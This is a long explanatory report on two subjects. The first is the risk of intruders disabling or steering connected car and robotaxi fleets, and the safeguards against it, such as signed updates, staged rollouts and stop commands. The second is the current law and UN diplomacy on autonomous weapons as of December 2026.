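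The four largest carmakers each accounted for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. If all the cars from any one of them stopped during rush hour, the modelled chance of city-wide disruption would be more than 40%. If the city's connected cars were instead divided among 20 separate networks, losing one network would have a less than 10% chance of splitting the city into disconnected parts.

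The estimate for a single carmaker assumes that every one of its cars is connected and open to the same attack. Vivek and colleagues' own figure of 40 million connected vehicles was only about one in seven of all vehicles in the United States, so the assumption was unrealistic in 2019, but it becomes more realistic as older cars go out of use.

The model also assumes that no car reaches the kerb and nobody pushes one aside. If half the cars in the example pulled over, three would remain in each lane, leaving only nine pairs, and the chance of a blocked road would fall from 64% to about 23%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether cars make their controlled stops in the lane or at the kerb.

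Another simulation, *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), includes the traffic that builds up after an attack. In the simulation, cars queue behind one blocked road, the queue spills into neighbouring roads, and eventually the whole grid stops. This seems too pessimistic as a forecast, because breakdowns block real roads every day, but drivers turn round or police clear the way. An earlier model, *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017), suggests that the traffic risks of connected cars appear sooner than the benefits, if we measure both by how many vehicles get through.

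Today's robotaxi fleets are too small to cause the worst of these results. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars are spread over several cities, so the Manhattan model suggests that stopping them all would cause local jams rather than split a city into disconnected areas. The model is more relevant to ordinary connected cars, which are far more numerous.

### How worried to be

The case for alarm rests partly on shared software, and partly on AI making intrusion cheaper. The DJI engineer used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum cleaner communicated with the company's servers. Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when simply pointed at the code, and discovered new ones too. PCA Cyber Security counted 345 new automotive vulnerabilities in one quarter, with more than twice as many high-severity cases as before. (PCA sells security services,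 and a higher count may partly reflect more people looking.)

AI also helps defenders, who can find and repair the same flaws first. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on how fast a company can deliver a repair. An attacker has little time to use a server flaw that takes two hours to fix. Easier discovery favours the attacker when cars wait 18 months for an update or a robot never gets one.

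Connected machines rely on cryptography to recognise genuine commands and updates, and a car may need that protection for 15 years. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency said AI companies had told it of discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are affected, so it isn't clear whether any vehicles are.

The variety of machines on the road is one reason not to overstate the risk. One flaw rarely reaches every brand, although brands can share software, as the two carmakers with the same login supplier did. Driverless cars can also brake for obstacles without a server. An intruder who could only send a taxi to a false destination would cause a nuisance, because the taxi would still avoid pedestrians. To make it hit them, the intruder would have to defeat the driving software.

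There is also no publicly known case, as of early December 2026, of anyone taking over a fleet of road vehicles and steering it to hurt people. This is only somewhat reassuring, because companies can't find evidence of misuse that their records don't capture. Criminals with access may also have preferred to profit from stealing cars or owners' data, since crashing a car generally earns them nothing.

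It therefore seems sensible to assume that a serious intruder could locate the machines in a connected fleet, and to plan for the whole fleet being disabled, since comparable failures have already happened. An intruder is much less likely to be able to steer a fleet of road vehicles. If the intruder had to enter the company's systems, produce an update that the cars accept and defeat the checks on board, with a one-in-ten chance of success at each step, the chance of succeeding at all three would be 1 in 1,000, provided the steps were independent. But an insider who can approve updates and change the on-board checks can already do all three, and so can a government that can give that person orders.

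## Reducing the risk that a fleet is misused

Suppose a company runs 10,000 driverless taxis and wants to stop anyone from disabling them or steering them into people. It needs several safeguards, because one that stops a hacker may not stop a bribed engineer or catch a tired programmer's mistake. The design of the car comes first, since it is the hardest thing to change once the taxis are on the road.

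### Separating the driving functions

The entertainment system and the owner's app shouldn't be able to send commands to the brakes, steering or motor. The researchers who cut a Jeep's engine in 2015 got in through its entertainment system, and proper separation would have limited them to functions like the radio. Separation wouldn't have helped against the flaws in Kia's and Subaru's accounts, because those accounts are meant to locate and unlock cars.

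Equipment added later can undo the separation. American heavy trucks must carry an electronic logging device, which records driving hours and connects directly to the engine's control computer. The truckers' association OOIDA complains, in Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA’s support for Connected Vehicle bill*, that the government set only minimal security standards for these devices and lets makers certify their own. OOIDA fears that malware could spread through them from truck to truck. An operator should therefore ask for a list of every device and message that can reach the driving functions, including devices fitted after purchase.

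### Signed updates and a second approver

Separation can't protect the driving functions from a malicious update, because updates have to reach them. The maker can use a secret key to compute a digital signature for each update. Each car uses a matching public key to check that the update was signed with the secret key and hasn't been altered since. An intruder who breaks into the update server but doesn't have the secret key can't install their own software on the cars. But a signature doesn't guarantee that the software is safe, and anyone who controls the secret key can sign any update.

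A second approver reduces that last risk. Suppose 20 engineers can each release an update alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being bribed, blackmailed or tricked. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 2% a year. If each release needs two engineers, an attacker has to get to two of them, and the chance falls to about 0.02%. This assumes that the two are independent, but one convincing fake email may fool both, and a government can give orders to both. The second engineer also has to read the update, because approving it unread adds no protection.

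Signatures depend on mathematics that somebody may one day break. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and these discoveries prompted the National Security Agency's December warning. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Their statement doesn't mention vehicles or signed updates, so it isn't evidence that anyone can forge an update for a car. It is still a good reason for an operator to find out which algorithm its cars use and whether the maker can replace it.

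Makers have to replace a car's signature algorithm before attackers can forge its signatures. If the car accepts a new algorithm only through an update signed with the old one, a forged update will later look the same to it as the maker's, and mechanics would have to visit every car. Newer schemes can fail as well, so makers should plan to change algorithms more than once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although the attack affects no system in use.

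### Releasing an update to 1% of the fleet first

Two honest engineers can still approve a bad update, so the company can send it to 1% of its 10,000 taxis and wait three days before updating the rest. A fault that shows in that time affects only 100 taxis, but one that first shows on the fourth day affects all 10,000.

A fault that appears more often is more likely to show in time. The table assumes that each taxi with the update has the same independent chance of showing the fault each day.

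| Daily chance that a taxi shows the fault | Chance of seeing it among 100 taxis in 3 days | Taxis affected per day after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost certain | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 1 |

Staging works very well against faults like the one that crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024, because those machines failed almost as soon as the update arrived. It works much less well against the fault in the third row. For a 95% chance of catching that fault, the company would have to update 100 taxis and wait 30 days, or update 1,000 and wait three. The first group also has to be varied, since 100 taxis in Phoenix won't reveal a fault that appears only on steep, foggy streets.

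Staging does little by itself against sabotage, because someone who writes a malicious update can make it behave perfectly until a date after the waiting period. Waiting is also risky when an update repairs a flaw that criminals already know about, because 9,900 taxis stay vulnerable in the meantime. The company needs a faster route for urgent repairs, and should guard it especially well because a saboteur would label their own update urgent.

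### Keeping collision avoidance on board

The car itself should decide whether a move is safe, whatever a remote adviser suggests. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate its trucks remotely and that a truck won't accept unsafe advice. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility gave similar assurances about its shuttles.

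Aurora says that neither its staff nor outsiders can remotely control a truck on the road. This fairly describes the channel its assistants use, but it is too broad a claim about the truck itself, because new software could remove the restriction.

Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely, but says this is a last resort. The car must be stationary when they take over, and it first checks the connection and its own condition. Remote driving is limited to 10 mph, at which a car has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 40 mph. This greatly reduces the harm an intruder could do, provided that the car, not the console, enforces the limit. Seven weeks before Tesla's letter, one of its executives told the Senate that the driving controls "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to Futurism. He may have meant that no outside command reaches the controls without passing checks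 on board, but a listener would hardly have guessed that remote driving was possible.

Removing the remote channel altogether isn't realistic yet. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman expects stranded robotaxis to need human help for the foreseeable future.

On-board collision avoidance also can't catch bad advice that doesn't lead to a collision. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The car didn't hit anything, so a check only for obstacles would not have rejected the advice. The car needs to check advice against traffic rules as well, and to give its own observation of a flashing red light more weight than a remote agent's "No".

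### Logging commands

Logs show the company which taxis received a bad command and may deter staff who know about them, although they don't block a first misuse. Aurora records each remote session under the employee's own user ID. May Mobility puts every suggestion in the vehicle's log and records its agents' screens. Its system also rejects expired commands, so nobody can copy a genuine "go ahead" and resend it later.

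Someone has to review the logs. Tesla audits selected sessions every week. If auditors check 1% of sessions at random, they have only about a 5% chance of catching an employee who misuses five sessions. An automatic alarm is better at detecting an attack on the whole fleet, because an account that commands 50 taxis in one minute is easy to distinguish from an agent helping one car at a time. The company should keep a copy of the log where the people who send commands can't edit it.

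### Rehearsing recovery

In June 2026, intelligence bodies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that having security controls is not enough and that leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. When Baidu's robotaxi fleet in Wuhan stopped in March, one passenger pressed the car's emergency button and was told that staff were on their way, the Los Angeles Times reported. Some people were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

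A rehearsal would have given Baidu a realistic estimate of how long rescue takes. If ten crews each need 30 minutes per taxi, they can clear 100 taxis in five hours, but 10,000 would take them about three weeks, working day and night. The company could not afford enough crews to clear that many quickly, so it also has to practise restarting taxis remotely with an older version of the software that it knows is clean.

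A fleet also needs backup staff. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said after Waymo's San Francisco stoppage that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff can shorten the queue of cars waiting for remote help, but they can't do much if an intruder has also disabled the system they work on.

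### The dilemma of a central stop command

If thousands of taxis are running hostile software, the company needs a command that halts them all at once. But anyone who gains control of that command can also halt the fleet, and their only goal may be to block a city's roads. Hostile software can also ignore the command unless the stop works through a separate circuit that software updates can't change.

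Dividing the fleet into groups with separate keys limits the damage from a stolen key but slows a fleet-wide stop. With 20 groups of 500 taxis, a thief with one key can stop 500 taxis instead of 10,000. But if the company authorises stops one group at a time and each takes 30 seconds, the last group keeps driving for ten minutes. Putting all 20 keys in one console would remove this delay but bring back the single point of failure.

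If every taxi stops automatically when it loses contact with the centre, no stop command is needed, but anybody who breaks the connection can stop the fleet. Trouble at the company's own servers can also stop it, as with the breath-testing devices that locked in March. Something similar may have happened in Wuhan. According to a July commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng, the taxis lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which made them stop in the middle of the road, and several rear-end collisions followed, though police had reported no injuries. In June, Chinese officials finished a draft national standard that would require a driverless car to handle a lost connection by itself. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in July that China was authorising robotaxis again after suspending them for several months.

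A reasonable compromise is for "stop" to mean "drive to the nearest safe place and park", with a separate command to halt immediately for cars that are already driving dangerously. Stopping the whole fleet would require two employees, though one could stop a single taxi. A taxi that lost contact would finish its trip, park and accept no more passengers. Finding the second employee might delay the stop by a minute, which would be terrible if somebody were steering taxis at pedestrians. But fleets have already stopped by accident, and nobody is publicly known to have steered one at people, so it seems right to accept a slightly slower stop that is harder to abuse.

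### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Two UN regulations already require some of this from vehicle makers. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and Regulation 156 covers software updates. Regulation 155 applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers with at least one electronic control unit, and some quad bikes with automated driving. An authority first certifies the maker's system for managing these risks and then approves the vehicle type.

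Both regulations are in force, and states are still amending them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) describes a proposal for the same authority to issue both the certificate and the approval. This would presumably stop makers from getting the certificate wherever the checks are easiest. In September the UN working party was still reviewing changes to Regulation 155, including separate approvals for components.

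The duties under Regulation 155 continue after a model goes out of production. In May, Germany asked what should happen when the maker itself closes down, in a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The question matters to anyone who buys a fleet from a young company, because the signing key may be lost, leaving nobody able to repair the taxis remotely, or it may pass to whoever buys the bankrupt company's assets, who could then change the taxis' software.

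These regulations govern manufacturers and largely don't cover a taxi company's own decisions, such as who may stop the fleet. The United States doesn't apply them, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance.

### The American rule on Chinese and Russian technology

American regulators have concentrated on who makes the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles* explains that companies from China and Russia "may be compelled to share data or allow remote access" to vehicles in the United States. The bureau's January 2025 rule therefore restricts vehicles, software and hardware linked to the two countries. Since 17 March 2026, Chinese and Russian companies may no longer supply software for connectivity or automated driving in cars sold in the United States unless the carmaker has an authorisation, according to DLA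 Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). The hardware restrictions begin with the 2030 model year.

Polestar, which the Chinese company Geely owns, is the first brand to lose the American market. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) points out that Geely also owns Volvo, which has not faced a similar ban, and infers that officials look at who develops and manages the software.

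Congress may soon make the ban stricter. *US lawmakers agree on bill to ban Chinese cars* (2026) reports that members of both parties agreed on the text of a Connected Vehicle Security Act on 2 December. The bill would treat a carmaker as Chinese if Chinese owners held more than 20% of it, or 15% from 2030. Mercedes-Benz, which is 19.67% Chinese-owned, would be under the first limit but might need an authorisation after the limit falls. In early December the bill still had to pass the House, which had scheduled a vote for 9 to 11 December, and the Senate.

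The rule addresses the risk that a government gives the maker orders, which signatures and second approvers can't remove. It does nothing about ordinary flaws in American, Japanese or German cars. It covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which leaves out full-size buses like the Yutong that Ruter tested in Norway. Protecting carmakers is part of the motive for the bill, since one of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, talks openly about Chinese cars undercutting the market. The security argument can still be right, but this motive is a reason to check whether each restriction addresses a specific route of access.

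### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements but excludes most road vehicles. The European Commission says lawmakers excluded cars and other vehicles for which EU law already makes Regulation 155 mandatory. IGARR's *Adoption of cybersecurity rules for L-category vehicles* (2025) describes a similar exclusion for motorcycles and other light vehicles.

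Automotive IQ's *Article 2(2)(c) Exempts Your Vehicle From the EU Cyber Resilience Act* warns that a device bolted onto an exempt vehicle may still fall under the Act. Robot vacuum cleaners and humanoids should also fall under it. This is useful because add-on devices and household robots have had some of the worst security flaws.

Since 11 September 2026, makers of covered products have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that this applies even to products the maker no longer supports. The duty to report doesn't oblige the maker to repair such a product, so its owner may learn of a flaw that nobody will fix. The full security requirements apply from December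 2027.

### The robot makers' pledge

Signed updates and logs can't stop an owner from strapping a gun to a robot. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies, including China's Unitree, promised not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or help others to do so. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) quotes the Boston Dynamics chief executive's concern about "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm robots on sale to the public.

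The promise about customers was weaker. The companies would try to prevent customers from arming the robots "when possible" and would explore technical features that might help, as reported in Engadget's *Boston Dynamics and other industry heavyweights pledge not to build war robots*. In the letter, the signatories also said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, according to ZME Science.

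Since then, Unitree's robots have appeared armed in the Chinese army's exercises, and in June 2026 the Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies, according to The Straits Times' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. Unitree has said its robots are for civilian use. An armed version of another model, the AS2-W, appeared in military drills weeks before the civilian robot's launch, according to Udinmwen's *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (2026).

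None of this proves that Unitree broke its pledge, because the reports don't establish who fitted the weapons or whether the company helped. An army can buy robots through a dealer, and Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged ones last year. But the pledge has not kept a signatory's robots from carrying guns. It provides for no inspections or penalties, and nobody outside the company can find out whether Unitree refuses spare parts and updates to a customer who arms its machines. To enforce the pledge, a government could make such refusals a condition of sale and check that they happen. Technical locks would add little, since a robot can't easily distinguish a rifle from any other load, and an owner with time and tools can replace its software.

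### Who answers for a hijacked fleet

Suppose an intruder steals an engineer's password, installs hostile software on all 10,000 taxis and kills several people. The intruder is guilty of the killings and of breaking into the system. But police may never identify the intruder, or may trace the attack to a country that won't hand anyone over. Even if the intruder is caught, few criminals could compensate the victims.

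The taxi company may be liable for negligence if it let one password give access to the whole fleet, or ignored a warning. It has a better defence if it took the precautions above and a capable intelligence service got past them. Victims may receive compensation in the meantime under the ordinary rules on crashes, but those rules don't settle who was at fault.

The maker may be liable if the intruder used a flaw in the car. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, software counts as a product, and courts consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective. The maker of a defective car owes victims the same compensation even if a hacker also contributed to the harm.

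A state is responsible under international law if its own agents carried out the attack or if it directed the people who did. This is hard to prove, particularly when a government has quietly ordered a maker to misuse its update system. Employees who carried out such an order could still face prosecution in the country where people died.

Several of these parties can be responsible at once. The person most at risk of unfair blame is the engineer whose password the intruder stole, because the log will show that engineer's name beside the fatal update. Before blaming the engineer, investigators should find out who decided to let a single account change 10,000 cars. Tesla requires its remote staff to use a physical security key as well as a password, which makes it harder for an intruder to take over an account but doesn't help if someone threatens an employee.

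## Checking which rules apply today

A reviewer who examines Harpy in December 2026 must apply much the same law as a year earlier. The rules of war cover autonomous weapons like any others, and no treaty deals with them specifically. People on both sides of the debate now cite several newer texts, but most of these are not legally binding.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
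|---|---|---|
| Rules of war in the Geneva Conventions and custom | In force | Every state and armed group that is fighting a war |
| Duty to review new weapons under Additional Protocol I | In force | States that have joined, including Britain, China and Russia but not the United States, Israel or Türkiye |
| The UN expert group's elements | Agreed in September | Nobody, by themselves |
| UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations | Passed in committee in October | Nobody |
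| A new UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Due after two more years of work | Nobody yet |
| US Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version, with a revision due since September | The Pentagon |
| US Senate rules on human judgment | Part of a draft defence bill | Nobody unless Congress passes them |

The elements are not law, although several of their paragraphs say what states "must" do. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate said that each "must" only reflects duties a state already has. Türkiye hasn't joined Protocol I, for example, so in its view the paragraph on legal reviews doesn't oblige it to conduct them. That was one government's reading, but the Group's instructions support it, since states had asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Before relying on a "must", a reviewer should find the older rule behind it and check that the state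 has accepted that rule.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group's report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding treaty, as reported in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

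The number of states that support a treaty depends on what counts as support. *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026) put the number that backed regulation at around 100. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against. Fewer supported moving to negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, of which 70 belonged to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 members, but it works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

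On 29 October, 163 states voted in New York for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and passes its resolutions on to the full Assembly, though some news reports call it a vote of the General Assembly.

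The full UN General Assembly passed its 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, according to its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and its 2024 resolution by 166 to 3. The 2024 resolution only set up informal consultations, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains, so about the same number of states now support a much stronger request.

In Geneva, Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the agenda. The United States proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines, whereas the ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within one year. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the diplomats announced a two-year compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning, which left open the legal status of the result. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they settled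 on "develop", while UN officials speaking English said "elaborate".

The change of verb probably matters less than the list of tasks. As a British minister described the tasks in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, states will consider how existing law applies to these weapons, what measures would implement it and *whether* it needs codifying or developing. They will then recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Governments that think existing law is enough can therefore spend the two years making that case.

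Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. She also acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both verdicts are fair, because the old mandate was only for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself, but the new one still leaves plenty of room for deliberation. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes.

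### The arguments over a treaty

The United States gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards's article describes. The US argued that the rules of war already apply, that states can adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that ratify it. It also argued that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be indiscriminate or to cause excessive injury, and that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.

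Voluntary rules may be quicker to update than a treaty once they exist, but they can be just as slow to write if every state has to consent to them. By the chair's account in a United Nations transcript, the expert group needed 30 days of formal meetings over three years to agree on non-binding elements. A treaty would divide states into members and non-members, as Protocol I already does, but voluntary guidelines wouldn't bind either group.

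The claim about indiscriminate effects is harder to assess without public data on these weapons' mistakes. The lack of proof that they are indiscriminate is therefore poor evidence that they are safe, and it doesn't show that they are dangerous either.

Supporters of a treaty rely partly on the argument from dignity. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told Alabama Public Radio that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is a moral red line, and "not something that you can fix with better technology". Supporters also have practical reasons. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches" to the same law, and the ICRC argues that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. A common standard should appeal to arms companies as well as to humanitarians, since a company that sells to several countries would rather not meet different rules in each.

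Some of the main developers of these weapons are among the states most likely to stay outside a treaty. The landmine precedent is mildly encouraging. Countries frustrated by the need for consensus took that subject outside the UN process and wrote the Ottawa Convention. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), the United States never ratified the convention but over time stopped deploying mines and reduced its stocks. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the convention since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so even states that join a treaty may not stay when they feel threatened.

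Supporters don't have to wait until 2028. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can trigger a negotiating conference, and by Human Rights Watch's count supporters have that majority. Opponents could still refuse to agree to a text there. The General Assembly could instead adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

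### The American directive and its overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. There seems to be no public report of a new version, and Vincent (2026) mentions none in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a detailed account of the department's plans for autonomous weapons. A reviewer should therefore check the Pentagon's list of directives for a revision and, if there is none, work from the 2023 text.

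In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the 2023 directive makes sure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, can be stopped and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them. The memorandum refers to removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego fears that rushed weapons will hit American troops, or that an enemy will trick one into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally expels American forces.

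Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons because they have to use them. That incentive is real, but it is weaker when a malfunction would endanger strangers far away rather than the soldiers who launch the weapon.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is wrong, or at least relies on a very loose meaning of "loop", because the directive sets up a procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets.

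In April the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new version of its targeting doctrine, the manual that explains how American forces choose what to hit. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV says that a chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for weapons, the human would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The chapter adds that the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. It says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the armed forces need clear ethical guidelines for them, but the document doesn't provide any.

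The doctrine indicates what kind of weapon a reviewer can expect, but it doesn't authorise any particular weapon, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the rules of war. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September also indicates what kind of weapon to expect. According to Vincent, the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027, and officials have written that Hegseth can delegate existing powers to it if Congress doesn't act.

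### What the Senate committee would add

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to supply one in its draft of the annual defence bill. As described by Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require that:

- human operators can supervise the system and intervene or end its operation
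- fail-safe mechanisms let people take manual control
- operators receive adequate monitoring data
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets

The draft would also write the Pentagon's review process into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

This would be a big change for a munition like Harpy. If nobody can recall it after launch, it would seem to fail the first requirement, unless a self-destruct timer counts as a way of ending its operation. The register would begin to fill the gap in public knowledge about errors if Congress or outside experts could read it.

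NOTUS complains that the draft bill doesn't specify what human judgment would look like, which is partly right. It covers an operator's need for information and a working means of stopping the weapon, but not the need for time or understanding. The committee could also have required a test with planted mistakes.

The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang called the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, so a reviewer should check the final Act before quoting either draft.

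A supplier's contract may be stricter than any of these rules. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred its AI models from fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. Hegseth has ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Where suppliers accept that term, only the law and the Pentagon's own policy will limit what the armed forces do with the software.

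### Britain and China

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select targets. The Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, and a minister has suggested that exceptional circumstances might justify removing the human from the decision. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose the targets. The minister who described the UN mandate to Parliament kept the 2022 wording and said that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. Britain used to argue that existing law was sufficient but has now joined the consensus on an instrument that may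 or may not be binding.

China abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told Excélsior that China's ambiguity is calculated, since it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured" and can decide for itself when they have. In September its delegate supported developing rules within the convention, by consensus. China risks little by taking this position while the United States and Russia block agreement.

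### Police, armed groups and converted machines

All these talks concern war. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the expert group's final report narrowed its scope from international law in general to the rules of war. An instrument based on the report might therefore not cover police. If somebody fits a delivery drone with an explosive and software that picks out people, the law that applies depends on who flies it.

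| Who uses the drone | Main law | Who has to assess it before use |
|---|---|---|
| An army at war | Rules of war | Weapons reviewers, where the state has a duty or policy of review |
| Police in peacetime | Human rights law and national rules on force | Depends on the country |
| An armed group in a civil war | Rules of war and national criminal law | Nobody |
| A criminal | Criminal law and aviation rules | Nobody |

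The substantive law is stricter for police than for soldiers at war. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing, and officers may not kill someone merely for belonging to a group, whereas soldiers may kill enemy combatants on that basis. WGCU raises the possibility of a swarm that kills everyone carrying a poster. Any government that has joined the Covenant would violate it by doing this. But police have no international duty of review as explicit as the one in Protocol I. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, came close to stating one in 2018, when it said that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation, in war or peace, unless they have established that the use respects the right to life. The committee's interpretations carry weight but aren't binding, and a police force with no weapons lawyers may not know about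 them.

The rules of war bind armed groups during a war, and courts can try their members for war crimes. Criminals outside a war face ordinary charges such as murder. A 1997 UN convention on terrorist bombings also requires member countries to prosecute or extradite people who set off explosive or other lethal devices in public places, which would cover many drone attacks. The law against the attack itself is therefore adequate, but preventing an attack is harder because some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Alabama Public Radio. A treaty could keep factory-made weapons off the market, but it would do less to stop someone from assembling one from a hobby drone and free software.

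Export controls cover some of the parts. The EU's rules on dual-use goods, for instance, let authorities require an export licence for an unlisted item if it may be meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. These rules don't apply to a drone that somebody buys and arms in the same town.

Some national laws deal with conversion directly. An American statute of 2018 forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration has authorised it, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000. The flight itself is the offence, so the law is useful to police who find an armed drone before anybody gets hurt. No federal equivalent appears to exist for robots that walk or drive.

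Civilian regulators oversee a machine before it is converted into a weapon. An aviation authority checks whether a delivery drone might fall on somebody, and vehicle regulators in many countries also check security against hacking. Neither usually has to consider how easily the owner could arm the machine. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a warehouse robot transferred to an army can leave the Act's scope just as it becomes a matter for weapons reviewers. If a police force buys the same robot and mounts a gun on it, the AI Act may still apply to the robot's software, but no treaty requires a weapons review of the gun and the robot together.
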